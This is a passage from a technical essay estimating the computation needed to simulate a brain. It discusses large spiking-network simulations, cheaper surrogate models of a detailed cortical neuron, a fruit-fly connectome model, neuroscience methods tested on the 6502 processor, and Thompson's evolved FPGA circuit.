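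Golosio and colleagues also ran a smaller model based on real anatomy. Its 4.1 million neurons represent one square millimetre of each of 32 visual areas in the macaque cortex. The model reproduces the kind of resting activity that experimenters record in lightly anaesthetised monkeys that aren't looking at anything.

Feng and colleagues went further in September 2026, with a preprint that describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They cite a 2024 simulation, the "Digital Brain", that had already reached the neuron count of a human brain, with about half as many synapses, and ran on 14,012 graphics processors. In the new simulation, brain scans determine how many neurons each small block of tissue contains and how likely two blocks are to be connected. The program draws the individual connections and their strengths at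 random. The neurons are integrate-and-fire units, and the synapses never change.

| Simulation | Neurons | Neuron model | Synapses | Host | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | Point | 8.9 trillion | 147,456 processors | about 640 |
| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | Point | 24 billion | 32 V100s | 15 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | Detailed | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku | up to 32 |
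| Human brain, 2026 | 86 billion | Point | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | not stated |

The last row has no slowdown because Feng and colleagues report about 2,900 seconds of computing but not how much simulated time this covered. They also report a speed of 24.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. This is the rate at which the machine worked, not the amount of computation needed to simulate one second of a human brain made of point neurons. If one simulated second took 100 seconds to run, it would require 100 times as many operations as the machine performed in one second.

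Feng and colleagues illustrate the model's behavior by plotting the spikes of 5,638 neurons from a part of the cortex that handles touch. The neurons fire fairly evenly in the normal version of the model and in more irregular clusters in a version with epilepsy. The plot compares only two resting states in a few thousand cells, so it provides very little evidence about the other 86 billion. The researchers acknowledge that the output of simulations like theirs doesn't yet match the signals from brain scanners.

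### Why the hosts do so little arithmetic

The 18,432 nodes have a combined peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so the human brain simulation used about 1.1% of peak. Even 1% is high for a simulation of point neurons. The macaque model, for example, ran on 32 V100 graphics processors. With five operations per neuron per step, steps of 0.1 milliseconds and five spikes per neuron per second, it needs roughly 3 × 10^11 operations per simulated second. At their single-precision rating, the 32 V100s could do that in under a millisecond, but they took 15 seconds.

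A spike takes very little arithmetic to simulate. It may add a single number to each of several thousand neurons, but those neurons are scattered across memory and across other processors. Golosio and colleagues identify communication between nodes as the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons. Recording the spikes also takes time. In their fastest configuration, switching the recording off reduced the running time by about 20% without changing what the network did.

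On LineShine, the average message a process broadcasts is 357 bytes, but network links tend to reach full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Feng and colleagues therefore bundle messages going the same way. The model also includes the brain's signal delays, so a spike takes 76 time steps on average to reach its target. The program can send the spike during that time, while the processors do other work. Compared with standard communication methods, this approach made the whole simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times faster without changing the model.

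Memory determines the minimum number of processors a simulation needs. The macaque model used 32 V100s because each could hold only one of the 32 areas. Each graphics processor on Leonardo has 64 gigabytes of memory and held 2.5 billion synapses, which allowed about 25 bytes per synapse. The human-scale network needs at least 4,608 LineShine nodes, which together have about 27 bytes of memory per synapse. IBM's machine had 144 terabytes in 2009, or 16 bytes per synapse. Over 17 years, the size of the largest networks has followed the amount of memory far more closely than the price of arithmetic.

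Programmers can get around the memory limit by doing more arithmetic. Because the connections in the LineShine model are random, a program can store the starting point of the random number generator instead of the connections, and recalculate a neuron's connections each time the neuron fires. In a test on less than 1% of the brain's regions, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of what it had been. The host performs more operations to simulate the same network, so its operation count partly reflects a shortage of memory. The method works only while the synapses stay unchanged, because the program would have to store the new state of each synapse that changed through learning.

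## Replacement tests: cheaper models that reproduce a detailed neuron

The operation count of a neuron simulation can include operations that barely affect the neuron's output. One way to test for these is to build a model that uses fewer operations, give both models the same inputs and compare the outputs. If the outputs match closely enough, the extra operations in the detailed simulation were overhead, at least for those inputs. The smaller model is a surrogate, like the neural networks that audio programmers train to imitate guitar pedals.

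### A seven-layer network for one neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; final version in *Neuron*, 2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London fitted neural networks to Hay's model of a large cortical neuron, the model behind Carlsmith's highest estimate. It represents a neuron from a region of rat cortex that handles touch. The model has 639 compartments and 12 types of ion channel. Each compartment has one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse, for a total of 1,278 inputs.

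The simulated neuron received random input spikes at rates that changed over time. At its peak, the total input equaled that of 8,000 excitatory synapses each receiving one spike per second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each receiving four. The neuron fired about once per second. A network had to use the recent input spikes to predict, for each millisecond, whether the neuron would fire and the voltage at its cell body.

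Ordinary fully connected networks failed to reproduce the detailed neuron. A temporal convolutional network, in which each layer applies the same weights to a window that slides through time, succeeded with seven layers of 128 units. On new data, its voltage predictions had a typical error of 0.71 millivolts and explained 94.6% of the variance. For spikes, its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.9911, so if we pick at random one millisecond with a spike and one without, the network gives the higher spike probability to the one with the spike 99.1% of the time.

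A model with an AUC of 0.99 can still predict more false spikes than real ones, because only about one millisecond in a thousand contains a spike. To turn probabilities into spikes, Beniaguev and colleagues chose a threshold that wrongly marks 0.2% of the silent milliseconds as spikes. That is about two false spikes per second, for a neuron that fires about once per second. Some of these may be real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late, which the score counts as errors.

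### Removing the NMDA receptors

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, channels at excitatory synapses whose current depends on the local voltage. Because of them, the effect of one synapse depends on whether its neighbours were active in the preceding tens of milliseconds. Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors and left only AMPA receptors, which don't depend on voltage. They also increased the input so that the neuron kept firing about once per second. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units then reached an AUC of 0.9913, compared with 0.9769 for a network of that size on the complete neuron.

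The one-layer network is much shallower than the seven-layer network, but it may not need much less arithmetic. The one-layer network fitted to the complete neuron had a 43-millisecond input window, so it needed 1,278 × 43 × 128, or 7.0 million, multiplications per millisecond. If the network for the neuron without NMDA receptors used the same window, it needed about three quarters as many multiplications as the seven-layer network. The experiment explains why a shallow network can't imitate this neuron, but it is weak evidence about how much computation the receptors add.

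### Less arithmetic, or only less time?

Carlsmith worked out the cost of the seven-layer network from the sizes of its layers:

first layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million multiplications per millisecond

other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million

The total is 9.2 million multiplications per millisecond. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, which also fits networks of this type, reports the same number of trainable parameters in Beniaguev's published code. The two numbers should match because the network uses each weight once per millisecond. An addition follows each multiplication, so the network performs about 18 million operations per millisecond, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. Carlsmith gives this figure in his text but 10^21 in his table, apparently because the table counts a multiplication and its addition as one operation.

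By the counting method used earlier for detailed neurons, Hay's model takes about 22 million operations per millisecond, so the network does almost as much arithmetic as the simulation it replaces. The reported speed-up of about 2,000 times therefore comes almost entirely from doing the arithmetic faster, probably because the convolutional network's output depends only on the input spikes, so a graphics processor can calculate thousands of milliseconds at once.

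Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their network an upper bound on the neuron's complexity, because their training might have missed a smaller one. One of their tests shows how loose such a bound can be. When they fitted a network to an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, a single hidden unit that looked back 80 milliseconds reached an AUC of 0.9971. Multiplying every input by its weight takes 16,000 operations per millisecond. The integrate-and-fire neuron needs about five, because it keeps a voltage from one step to the next instead of reprocessing its past input.

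### The same neuron with a memory

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, gave the surrogate a memory. They trained it on the data that Beniaguev's group had released, so both surrogates imitate the same simulated neuron. In each millisecond, the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron goes through these steps:

1. Each input has a trace that jumps when a spike arrives and then decays, with a time constant of 5 milliseconds.
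2. A small network with one hidden layer combines the traces with the current memory values and proposes a change Δm to each memory value.
3. Each memory value m decays at its own rate and takes in part of the proposed change: new m = κm + λ(1 − κ)Δm. Here κ is e^(−1/τ), where τ is the time constant in milliseconds, and λ is a fixed scaling factor.
4. Weighted sums of the memory values give the spike probability and the voltage.

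Training sets the weights and the time constants τ. With 20 memory values and about 53,000 parameters, the ELM neuron passed an AUC of 0.991, the threshold for sufficient accuracy that Spieler and colleagues took from the earlier work. Their Branch-ELM variant, which first sums neighbouring inputs along 45 stretches of dendrite, needed 8,104 parameters. With 15 memory values and 5,329 parameters, Branch-ELM still reached an AUC of 0.9915, with a voltage error of 0.66 millivolts.

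The number of parameters is a poor guide to the number of operations. A straightforward program multiplies every trace by its weights each millisecond, even though at most about 16 spikes arrive in that time. Since the traces all decay at the same rate, the program can instead keep one running total for each hidden unit, shrink it by the decay factor each millisecond, and add the weights of the new spikes. This gives the same results apart from rounding. The last column of the table uses this method, and for the convolutional network it skips the silent inputs in the first layer. The operation counts are calculated from the layer sizes, counting each tanh as 15 operations.

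| Surrogate | Parameters | AUC | Operations per ms, obvious program | Operations per ms, skipping silent inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 9.2 million | 0.9911 | 18 million | 7 million |
| LSTM network | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 530,000 | 27,000 |
| ELM | 53,000 | over 0.991 | 110,000 | 4,400 |
| Branch-ELM, 20 memory values | 8,104 | over 0.991 | 25,000 | 4,400 |
| Branch-ELM, 15 memory values | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 17,000 | 2,700 |

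The LSTM row assumes 50 units, which fits the parameter count that Spieler and colleagues report. The ELM and the larger Branch-ELM have the same number of operations because the sums along the branches can be added directly to the running totals.

The smallest surrogate takes about 2,700 operations per millisecond, roughly 7,000 times fewer than the original convolutional network and 8,000 times fewer than the detailed neuron. Simulating 10^11 such neurons would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about twice the figure for single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons. The simulated neuron did not change between 2020 and 2023, and the first network was so large mainly because convolutional networks are poorly suited to imitating a system with memory.

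We can also read the result in terms of closure, since 15 memory values and 30 running totals can replace thousands of voltages and channel variables and still predict this neuron's output about as well as anyone has required. Spieler and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the model had fewer than 10 to 20 memory values, had no time constant that could reach 25 milliseconds, or lacked the hidden layer.

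An ordinary integrate-and-fire neuron did much worse. Its AUC was 0.91, and its voltage error of 2.29 millivolts was over three times that of the smallest Branch-ELM. Spieler and colleagues suspect that the fitted neuron never reached its firing threshold, so better training might narrow the gap. Nobody has shown that 2,700 operations is the minimum.

### Why branches may add little computation

Carlsmith reports an argument from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, that dendrites can't add very much computation. Suppose a point neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, at one operation each, and applies one nonlinear function that takes ten operations, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, and the neuron adds up the results and applies its function to the sum, the total is 1,120. A branching tree can't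 have more of these functions than inputs, so even the most elaborate tree would need only about 11 times as many operations as the point neuron.

The argument assumes that the program processes every input at every time step. If it processes only the spikes that arrive, as in the last column of the table, the point neuron takes very little computation and the branches account for most of the total. Active dendrites can also send signals back along the tree, though Carlsmith thinks the tree's shape would still limit communication between branches. The ELM neuron doesn't test the argument directly, because its hidden units can combine inputs from anywhere on the neuron.

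Beniaguev and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the size of their network, suggesting that a single cortical neuron is itself a deep network. They proposed testing this by teaching a neuron a task that deep networks can do, such as classifying handwritten digits. Carlsmith agrees that success would be strong evidence, but points out that needing a large network to predict a neuron doesn't mean the neuron can do whatever the network can. A hurricane, for example, can't do everything a supercomputer can, even if meteorologists need one to predict it. Spieler and colleagues did train an ELM neuron to add pairs of spoken digits, but it had 100 memory values and 186,000 parameters, far more than an ELM neuron needed to imitate the cortical neuron. They caution against using such results to judge what living neurons can learn.

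### Human neurons

All these figures are for a rat neuron. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) compares convolutional networks fitted to models of human and rat neurons from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. Networks with 128 units per layer were less accurate for the human neuron at every network depth tested. The paper attributes this to the human neuron's larger, more complex dendrites and to its NMDA receptors, which respond more steeply to voltage.

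A human neuron may therefore need more than 2,700 operations per millisecond. We can't estimate how many more from the accuracy of convolutional networks, because that method overestimated the number for the rat neuron by a factor of thousands. Fitting an ELM neuron to the human model would be a better test.

An average score can also hide errors in rare events that matter to a circuit. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* therefore tests whether a surrogate built from convolutional and LSTM layers reproduces particular effects of NMDA receptors. The surrogate reproduced coincidence detection, in which two inputs trigger a spike only if they arrive close together in time, and the way the neuron's firing rate changed with the share of NMDA receptors at its synapses.

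### A fly brain made of integrate-and-fire neurons

While these tests compare one simulation with another, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) compared a simulation with living animals in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They modelled 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain as leaky integrate-and-fire units. The connections came from the connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and synapses reconstructed from electron microscope images, and each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter determined whether it excited or inhibited others. They took the remaining settings from earlier studies, except for one free parameter, which set how much a single synapse changes the voltage. At five operations per neuron for each 0.1-millisecond step, updating all the neurons takes about 6 billion FLOP/s, which a desktop computer can manage.

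Shiu and colleagues imitated the taste of sugar by making the simulated sugar-sensing neurons fire. They then looked at MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ. When the sugar neurons fired 100 times per second, MN9 responded in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 responded in one run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

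They also activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the simulation and in flies whose neurons they had made sensitive to light. The simulation predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of these did make the flies extend the proboscis. So did four of the other 95. The predictions were therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but most types have no effect, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been correct for 87%. A fairer summary is that the simulation identified 10 of the 14 types that move the proboscis, with one false positive.

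It also correctly predicted how a little-understood group of taste neurons, Ir94e, affects feeding. In the simulation, these neurons discouraged feeding but couldn't stop the response to strong sugar, and experiments with flies showed the same.

Two of the failures have likely explanations. In real flies, activating a neuron type called Phantom makes the fly extend its proboscis. Phantom inhibits Scapula, which inhibits a neuron that drives MN9. In the simulation, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting Scapula changes nothing. The simulation also missed the role of a type called Usnea, probably because it doesn't include neuropeptides, a class of signalling molecules. When the researchers reduced the activity of a gene that Usnea cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

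Neither failure suggests that the neurons needed hundreds of compartments. Giving them some background activity, or adding a few variables for slow chemical signals, would take little extra computation. But the test was easy in some respects. It mainly checked whether one motor neuron fires at all, and Shiu and colleagues say the absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

### What the tests leave out

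The ELM neuron copies Hay's model, so it inherits any mistakes in Hay's equations. A surrogate can remove a simulation's overhead but can't add a mechanism the simulation lacks, such as the neuropeptides that Usnea seems to need.

A surrogate may also fail on inputs unlike those in its training data. Beniaguev and colleagues found some evidence against this when they modeled a single dendritic branch with nine synapses. They trained a network with four hidden units on random spikes, and it predicted the peak voltage when the synapses fired in a regular sequence, with a correlation of 0.99. But the full neuron model has far more synapses, 1,278. Carlsmith describes a related problem with models of the roughly 30 neurons that control rhythmic movements in a crab's stomach. Simple models reproduce the rhythms, but Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told him that most of them can't reproduce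 its smooth transitions between modes of operation.

A good fit to one neuron also doesn't guarantee that a network of surrogates would work. Each surrogate would receive the others' spikes, including false ones, and the errors could build up. But the brain may tolerate such errors. Carlsmith notes that Beniaguev's test requires very precise predictions of individual spikes and voltages, which may be more than any task needs.

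Learning is the largest omission. The synapses in the training data had fixed strengths, and Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that learning would change only the first layer of their network. If so, learning might take little computation. Carlsmith tentatively estimates three to five operations per update for simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on both sides. With 16 spikes arriving per millisecond, that adds fewer than 100 operations to the 2,700. Learning by gradient descent, the standard method in AI, would roughly double the total, and models that give each synapse several interacting variables might multiply it by up to 30.

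These estimates assume that the surrogate calculates whatever the learning rule needs. In real neurons, changes at a synapse can depend on the activity of receptors in the nearby dendrite. The ELM neuron predicts only the spikes and the voltage at the cell body, so a program that used such a rule would also have to calculate some of the dendrite's local voltages.

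## Experiments on finding the right level of description

Engineers can simulate a chip as bits or instructions because they know its design, and so know which physical details they can ignore. For a brain, researchers would have to find out by experiment which details they can ignore. The surrogate models above copied a simulated neuron, whose inputs and outputs the researchers could record completely, which isn't yet possible with living neurons. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019* (2019) that researchers can't reliably measure how a neuron responds to a particular pattern of spikes across its synapses. They can't observe all of a neuron's synapses at once, and a laser that activates synapses has to move from one to the next. Integrate-and-fire models predict a neuron's spikes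 very accurately when experimenters inject current into the cell body, but those experiments bypass the dendrites.

Even perfect recordings might not be enough. One way to test this is to apply the methods of neuroscience to a device whose design we already know.

### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers with hammer damage. All those that can't display video properly have damaged video cards, so she concludes that the card is necessary for the display. Brown asks whether she now understands how the computer works.

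In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a version of this experiment on the simulated 6502. They simulated the Visual6502 netlist with the Atari's graphics chip and treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the behaviours of an unfamiliar animal. Each game ran for ten simulated seconds from startup, with nobody playing. They could read the state of every transistor and wire without noise, which no experiment on a brain comes close to.

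They first damaged the transistors one at a time, forcing each one's control wire high so that it stayed permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. They did this for 3,510 transistors, leaving out another 1,018 that serve only as pull-ups.

| Games that no longer started | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
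| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The transistors in the second row belong to simple circuits such as adders, which any program can use, so they are not specific to *Donkey Kong*. A transistor in an adder may matter to one game and not to another only because one game needed it before showing its first picture. Testing other games would probably give a different list.

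Removing parts also can't reveal most of the excess computation in a simulation. Jonas and Kording found 1,565 transistors that could be removed without harm, though they tested them only individually. Even if a program could leave out all of them at once, it would have only 45% fewer transistors to simulate. An instruction-level emulator needs roughly 24,000 times fewer host instructions than a switch-level simulation, and it simulates none of the transistors, not even the 1,560 that every game needs. It replaces whole groups of transistors with a few variables, so a simulation can leave out parts that are essential to the device.

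### Recording from the transistors

To imitate recordings from neurons, Jonas and Kording counted a "spike" whenever a transistor turned on. They plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, just as neuroscientists often plot a neuron's firing rate against some property of what the animal sees, called a tuning curve. A few transistors responded strongly to brightness, but the five shown in the paper have no direct role in setting it. The transistors' activity probably changed with the stage of the game, as the picture did.

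They then looked for transistors that switched on together. In a sample of 64, most pairs were at best weakly correlated, so the transistors seemed to be independent. But the number that switched on at the same moment differed greatly from what independent transistors would produce. Groups of neurons also combine weak pairwise correlations with strong overall coordination. Some neuroscientists hope to learn from this pattern how neurons interact, but in the chip the same pattern comes from ordinary switches following a program.

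Jonas and Kording averaged the activity in each area of the chip, much as brain scanners and some electrodes do, and found rhythms that differed from area to area. These rhythms were also by-products of the program. They then tested for Granger causality, which means that predictions of one signal from its own past improve when another signal's past is added. They correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic, but in *Pitfall* they missed the accumulator's effect on the other registers.

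An algorithm that sorts transistors by their connections did somewhat better. In the part of the chip containing three of the registers, it separated the clocked transistors that store bits from those that mostly form inverters, and found another group that connects the registers to a shared set of wires. These groups correspond to real functions, but they fall far short of describing how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction, which is what Jonas and Kording wanted the methods to reveal.

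### Why six signals weren't enough

Dimensionality reduction summarises the activity of many parts with a few signals, so of all these methods it comes closest to searching for a higher level of description. Jonas and Kording described the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of six signals. They chose six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results, and compared these signals with 25 whose purpose they knew. One of the six followed the chip's clock, another the clock's opposite phase, and a third the wire that switches between reading and writing memory.

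All three matter to the chip, but they are not enough to run a game. The 6502's registers hold more than 50 bits, and many of those bits can change what the program does next. A bit that seldom changes contributes little to the overall activity, so a method that looks for large, shared patterns tends to miss it. The six signals therefore summarise the transistors' past activity but do not contain enough information to predict what happens next, so they fail the closure condition.

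Jonas and Kording suggest several reasons for the poor results. Every game uses most of the chip's functions at once, and they watched only the start of each game. Their method could find only linear relationships and couldn't look for circuits within circuits. They expected clearer results from experiments that controlled exactly what code the chip ran, for instance by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. Knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have searched for one. Neuroscientists don't have an equivalent list of parts to look for.

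### Replies to the experiment

Neuroscientists disagreed about how much the result applies to their own work. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. He argued that brains have far more redundancy than a processor and change their own circuits as they learn, so they have no separate software. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory mostly agreed with Jonas and Kording. In his view, scientists can assign functions to areas of the brain without understanding how the brain computes.

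The differences Sejnowski lists are real, but several of them should make the brain harder to analyse than the 6502, which is small and deterministic and has circuits that stay the same from one experiment to the next. Neither success nor failure on the chip could settle whether the methods work on brains, but the failure does show that they can produce convincing results about signals that have little to do with how a device works.

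In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster proposes a better experiment. Someone could vary the voltages on a single transistor to learn what it does, then do the same with a handful of transistors to identify the logic gates, and then with larger circuits such as adders. Combined with the wiring diagram, the results should give a description that would satisfy an engineer. For brains, we have a reasonable account of a single neuron's electrical behaviour, but we don't know what the next larger unit is, or whether the brain has a hierarchy of units at all.

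Benster also describes experiments in which Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed small groups of neurons in young zebrafish. After they damaged an area thought to be important for swimming and posture, the fish swam more often. Most of the chip's lesions had a simpler outcome, since a game either started or didn't. Researchers can learn more from damage to a brain, but its effects are harder to interpret.

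Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, recommends a different test device, the artificial neural network. These networks share some basic properties with brains, and training sets their connections, so no engineer knows in advance how they perform a task. Lindsay considers this an advantage because someone who already knows the answer can easily believe that a method found it. With a trained network, researchers would have to use the method to form a hypothesis, predict the effect of some change to the network, and then make the change to test the prediction.

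Work on artificial networks has cast doubt on tuning curves. Lindsay cites several studies in which individual units' strong responses to particular inputs mattered much less to performance than neuroscientists tend to assume, and were sometimes associated with worse performance. She thinks it reasonable to expect some description of a network shorter than a list of all its weights and activity values, though she doesn't promise that every network has a simple explanation.

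### A circuit that nobody designed

The 6502 has a clean digital level because engineers built it that way. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that evolved without a designer. Thompson used an FPGA, the kind of reconfigurable chip on which Monta later ran the 6502. The circuit had to distinguish 1 kHz from 10 kHz square waves by holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

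Telling the two tones apart would be easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input, but Thompson allowed neither. The circuit could use only 100 cells, in a 10 by 10 corner of the chip, and each cell computes a simple logic function. A cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 100,000 and 1,000,000 nanoseconds.

A genetic algorithm searched for a solution as follows:

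1. It started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. Each string set the function and connections of all 100 cells.
2. It loaded each string into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two.
3. It kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly changing existing strings, with better strings more likely to be parents. On average it changed 2.7 bits per string.
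4. It repeated steps 2 and 3 with the new strings.

The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. Later circuits produced waveforms that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital designer. By about generation 4,100 the output was perfect, and the full 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. Earlier attempts had failed when the score depended only on whether the output counted as 0 or 1. The score had to reward small voltage changes that a purely digital description would ignore.

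Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and left it fixed if the circuit still worked just as well. Unlike the lesions in the 6502, these changes accumulated, so he found a large set of cells that could all be fixed at the same time without making the circuit work worse. Some cells had effects too small for the program to measure individually, but fixing all of them together made a noticeable difference. In those cases he had to watch the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes.

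The circuit needed 32 of the 100 cells. Some of the 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit work less well. One of these cells was crucial, although its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggests that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

### Why a logic simulation fails

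A logic-level simulation of this circuit would leave out those effects. It wouldn't use an unconnected cell to calculate the output, so fixing that cell's value couldn't change the result. It would also treat every voltage as 0 or 1. In normal digital design, signals have time to settle before anything depends on them, but here the cells form feedback loops without a clock, so intermediate voltages can affect what happens next.

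Later measurements made the failure clearer. According to the logic diagram, the main feedback loops settle to fixed values within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high and stay there until it goes low. The circuit should therefore be in the same digital state at the end of a 50-microsecond high pulse (from the 10 kHz tone) and a 500-microsecond one (from the 1 kHz tone). Yet if the output starts high, it stays high after the short pulse and goes low after the long one. It settles on the right value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, even though tests detected no activity in the loops during the pulse. Because the same digital state can lead to different outputs, no rule that uses only bits can predict the output. Some other physical quantity in the circuit must record how long the pulse lasted.

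Simulations of the logic diagram with many different delays and stray capacitances never reproduced the circuit's behaviour, and a copy made from separate chips didn't work either. The circuit's position on the chip also affected its performance. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another 10 by 10 region of the same FPGA, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

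A detailed physical simulation of the 32 cells would take about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, assuming 50 transistors per cell, 500 operations per transistor per round, three rounds per time step and steps of a tenth of a nanosecond. A program that measures the length of each pulse and compares it with a threshold needs two operations per pulse, or 20,000 per second for the higher tone. The simulation would therefore take about a trillion times as much computation as the program, and still 10 billion times as much if longer steps during quiet periods saved 99% of the work.

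So the circuit has no usable digital level, but its task still takes very little computation. A replacement that only has to recognise the tones can ignore the circuit completely. It would need to simulate all of the physics only if it had to behave like this circuit at every internal point.

### Brains and their chemistry

As the philosopher Rosa Cao describes them, brains are more like Thompson's circuit than like a processor. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (2019), she argues that brains use their biochemistry to compute efficiently, rather than shielding their functions from it as chips shield their bits from physical disturbances. Proteins in the brain interact on their own, whereas a computer simulating them has to calculate each interaction. She mentions that researchers have put a lot of work and computing power into modelling the bacterium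 *E. coli*, a single cell, and still can't reproduce its behaviour.

De Schutter argues for a similar view from evolution. If each protein or cell had a function that nothing else could perform, a single harmful mutation could disable the whole system. Evolution therefore favours parts with overlapping functions, and tends to add complexity instead of removing it. He told Open Philanthropy that scientists can't yet set any limit on the biological detail that might matter, and that many common simplifications are habits without a solid scientific basis. For example, most network models leave out the fact that only about 20% of spikes cause a synapse in the central nervous system to release its neurotransmitter. A program might be able to imitate this with simple random numbers, or the brain might control the randomness in a more complicated way.

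These are good reasons to distrust any particular simplification, but they are weaker evidence that the brain's tasks require a lot of computation. Cao herself thinks that a model containing only the dynamics that matter for some set of tasks might take little computation to run, but she finds it hard to have intuitions about how much it would take without a way to identify those dynamics.

Overlapping functions are also partly a reason to think less detail is needed, because the exact state of one part may matter less if another can take over from it. Animals also evolve under more varied conditions than Thompson's circuit did. His circuit worked across the 10 °C range it had been exposed to during evolution, but was no longer perfect when he warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C. To get a sturdier circuit, he proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures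 and supply voltages. Every animal grows a new brain with slightly different cells, so genes that work only with one exact arrangement are unlikely to spread. This suggests that the brain tolerates many small differences, though we can't tell from this which ones.

Carlsmith also heard, but hadn't investigated, an evolutionary argument that neurons are simple. The first neurons probably did something basic, such as linking a stimulus to a response, and evolution may have found it easier to rearrange them than to build complicated computations into each cell. Human neurons also don't seem very different from those of much simpler animals.

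### Noise and limited signals

Noise may limit how much detail can matter. Carlsmith cites Anders Sandberg's observation that random behaviour of ion channels can shift the timing of spikes by milliseconds. A detailed simulation may update the neuron 40 times per millisecond. If the brain can't rely on a spike's exact timing, much of this precision is probably unnecessary for the brain's tasks, even if the equations need short steps to stay accurate.

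This is hard to quantify, and Carlsmith didn't try. Averaging over n neurons with independent noise reduces the error by a factor of √n, so 10,000 neurons that are each off by a millisecond can together give a time accurate to 10 microseconds. He notes that neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to even smaller timing differences, possibly by combining less precise inputs. A detail that noise hides in one neuron could still affect the average if it shifts thousands of neurons in the same direction.

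Some experts told Carlsmith that neurons exchange too little information to be doing much computation. If each synapse receives one spike per second, and the spike's timing can be distinguished to a millisecond, each spike carries about 10 bits. A neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses would then receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second. Carlsmith supposes, for illustration, that it sends out about 10 bits per second.

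Processing a small number of bits can require a huge amount of computation. Carlsmith's counterexample is RSA-240, a product of two primes that is about 800 bits long. Factoring it took about 900 years of processor time. Neurons presumably don't factor large numbers, so the argument may be right about them, but it needs an additional reason to think that their outputs depend on their inputs in a simple way. The replacement tests provide some evidence that they do. The smallest surrogate for Hay's neuron uses 2,700 operations per millisecond and receives up to 16 spikes in that time, which is about 17 operations per bit if each spike carries 10 bits. That figure is for one simulated rat neuron with fixed synapses.

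### Could a single neuron be too much detail?

The right level might even be above the neuron. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that the brain uses very many neurons to represent each variable, probably because a single neuron would be too unreliable. Computers don't have this problem, so a program could store the variable once. Carlsmith also cites work by Wärnberg and Kumar reporting that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons stays close to a space with about ten dimensions, so about ten numbers would describe most of what the network is doing at any moment.

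If ten variables could replace 1,000 neurons, and each variable took as much computation as one neuron, the simulation would need a hundredth of the computation. Carlsmith says that summarising groups of neurons could greatly reduce the computation needed, and that he would investigate this first if he had more time.

Jonas and Kording's work on the 6502 is a reason for caution, because they also described thousands of transistors with six signals, and those left out most of what the program depended on. The comparison isn't exact, since they chose six for ease of interpretation, not because six signals captured nearly all the activity. But a small summary of activity is useful in a simulation only if its current values are enough to predict its later ones. Ten variables might describe almost everything a network of neurons does during one task but miss a few rare spikes that determine what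 the animal does next.

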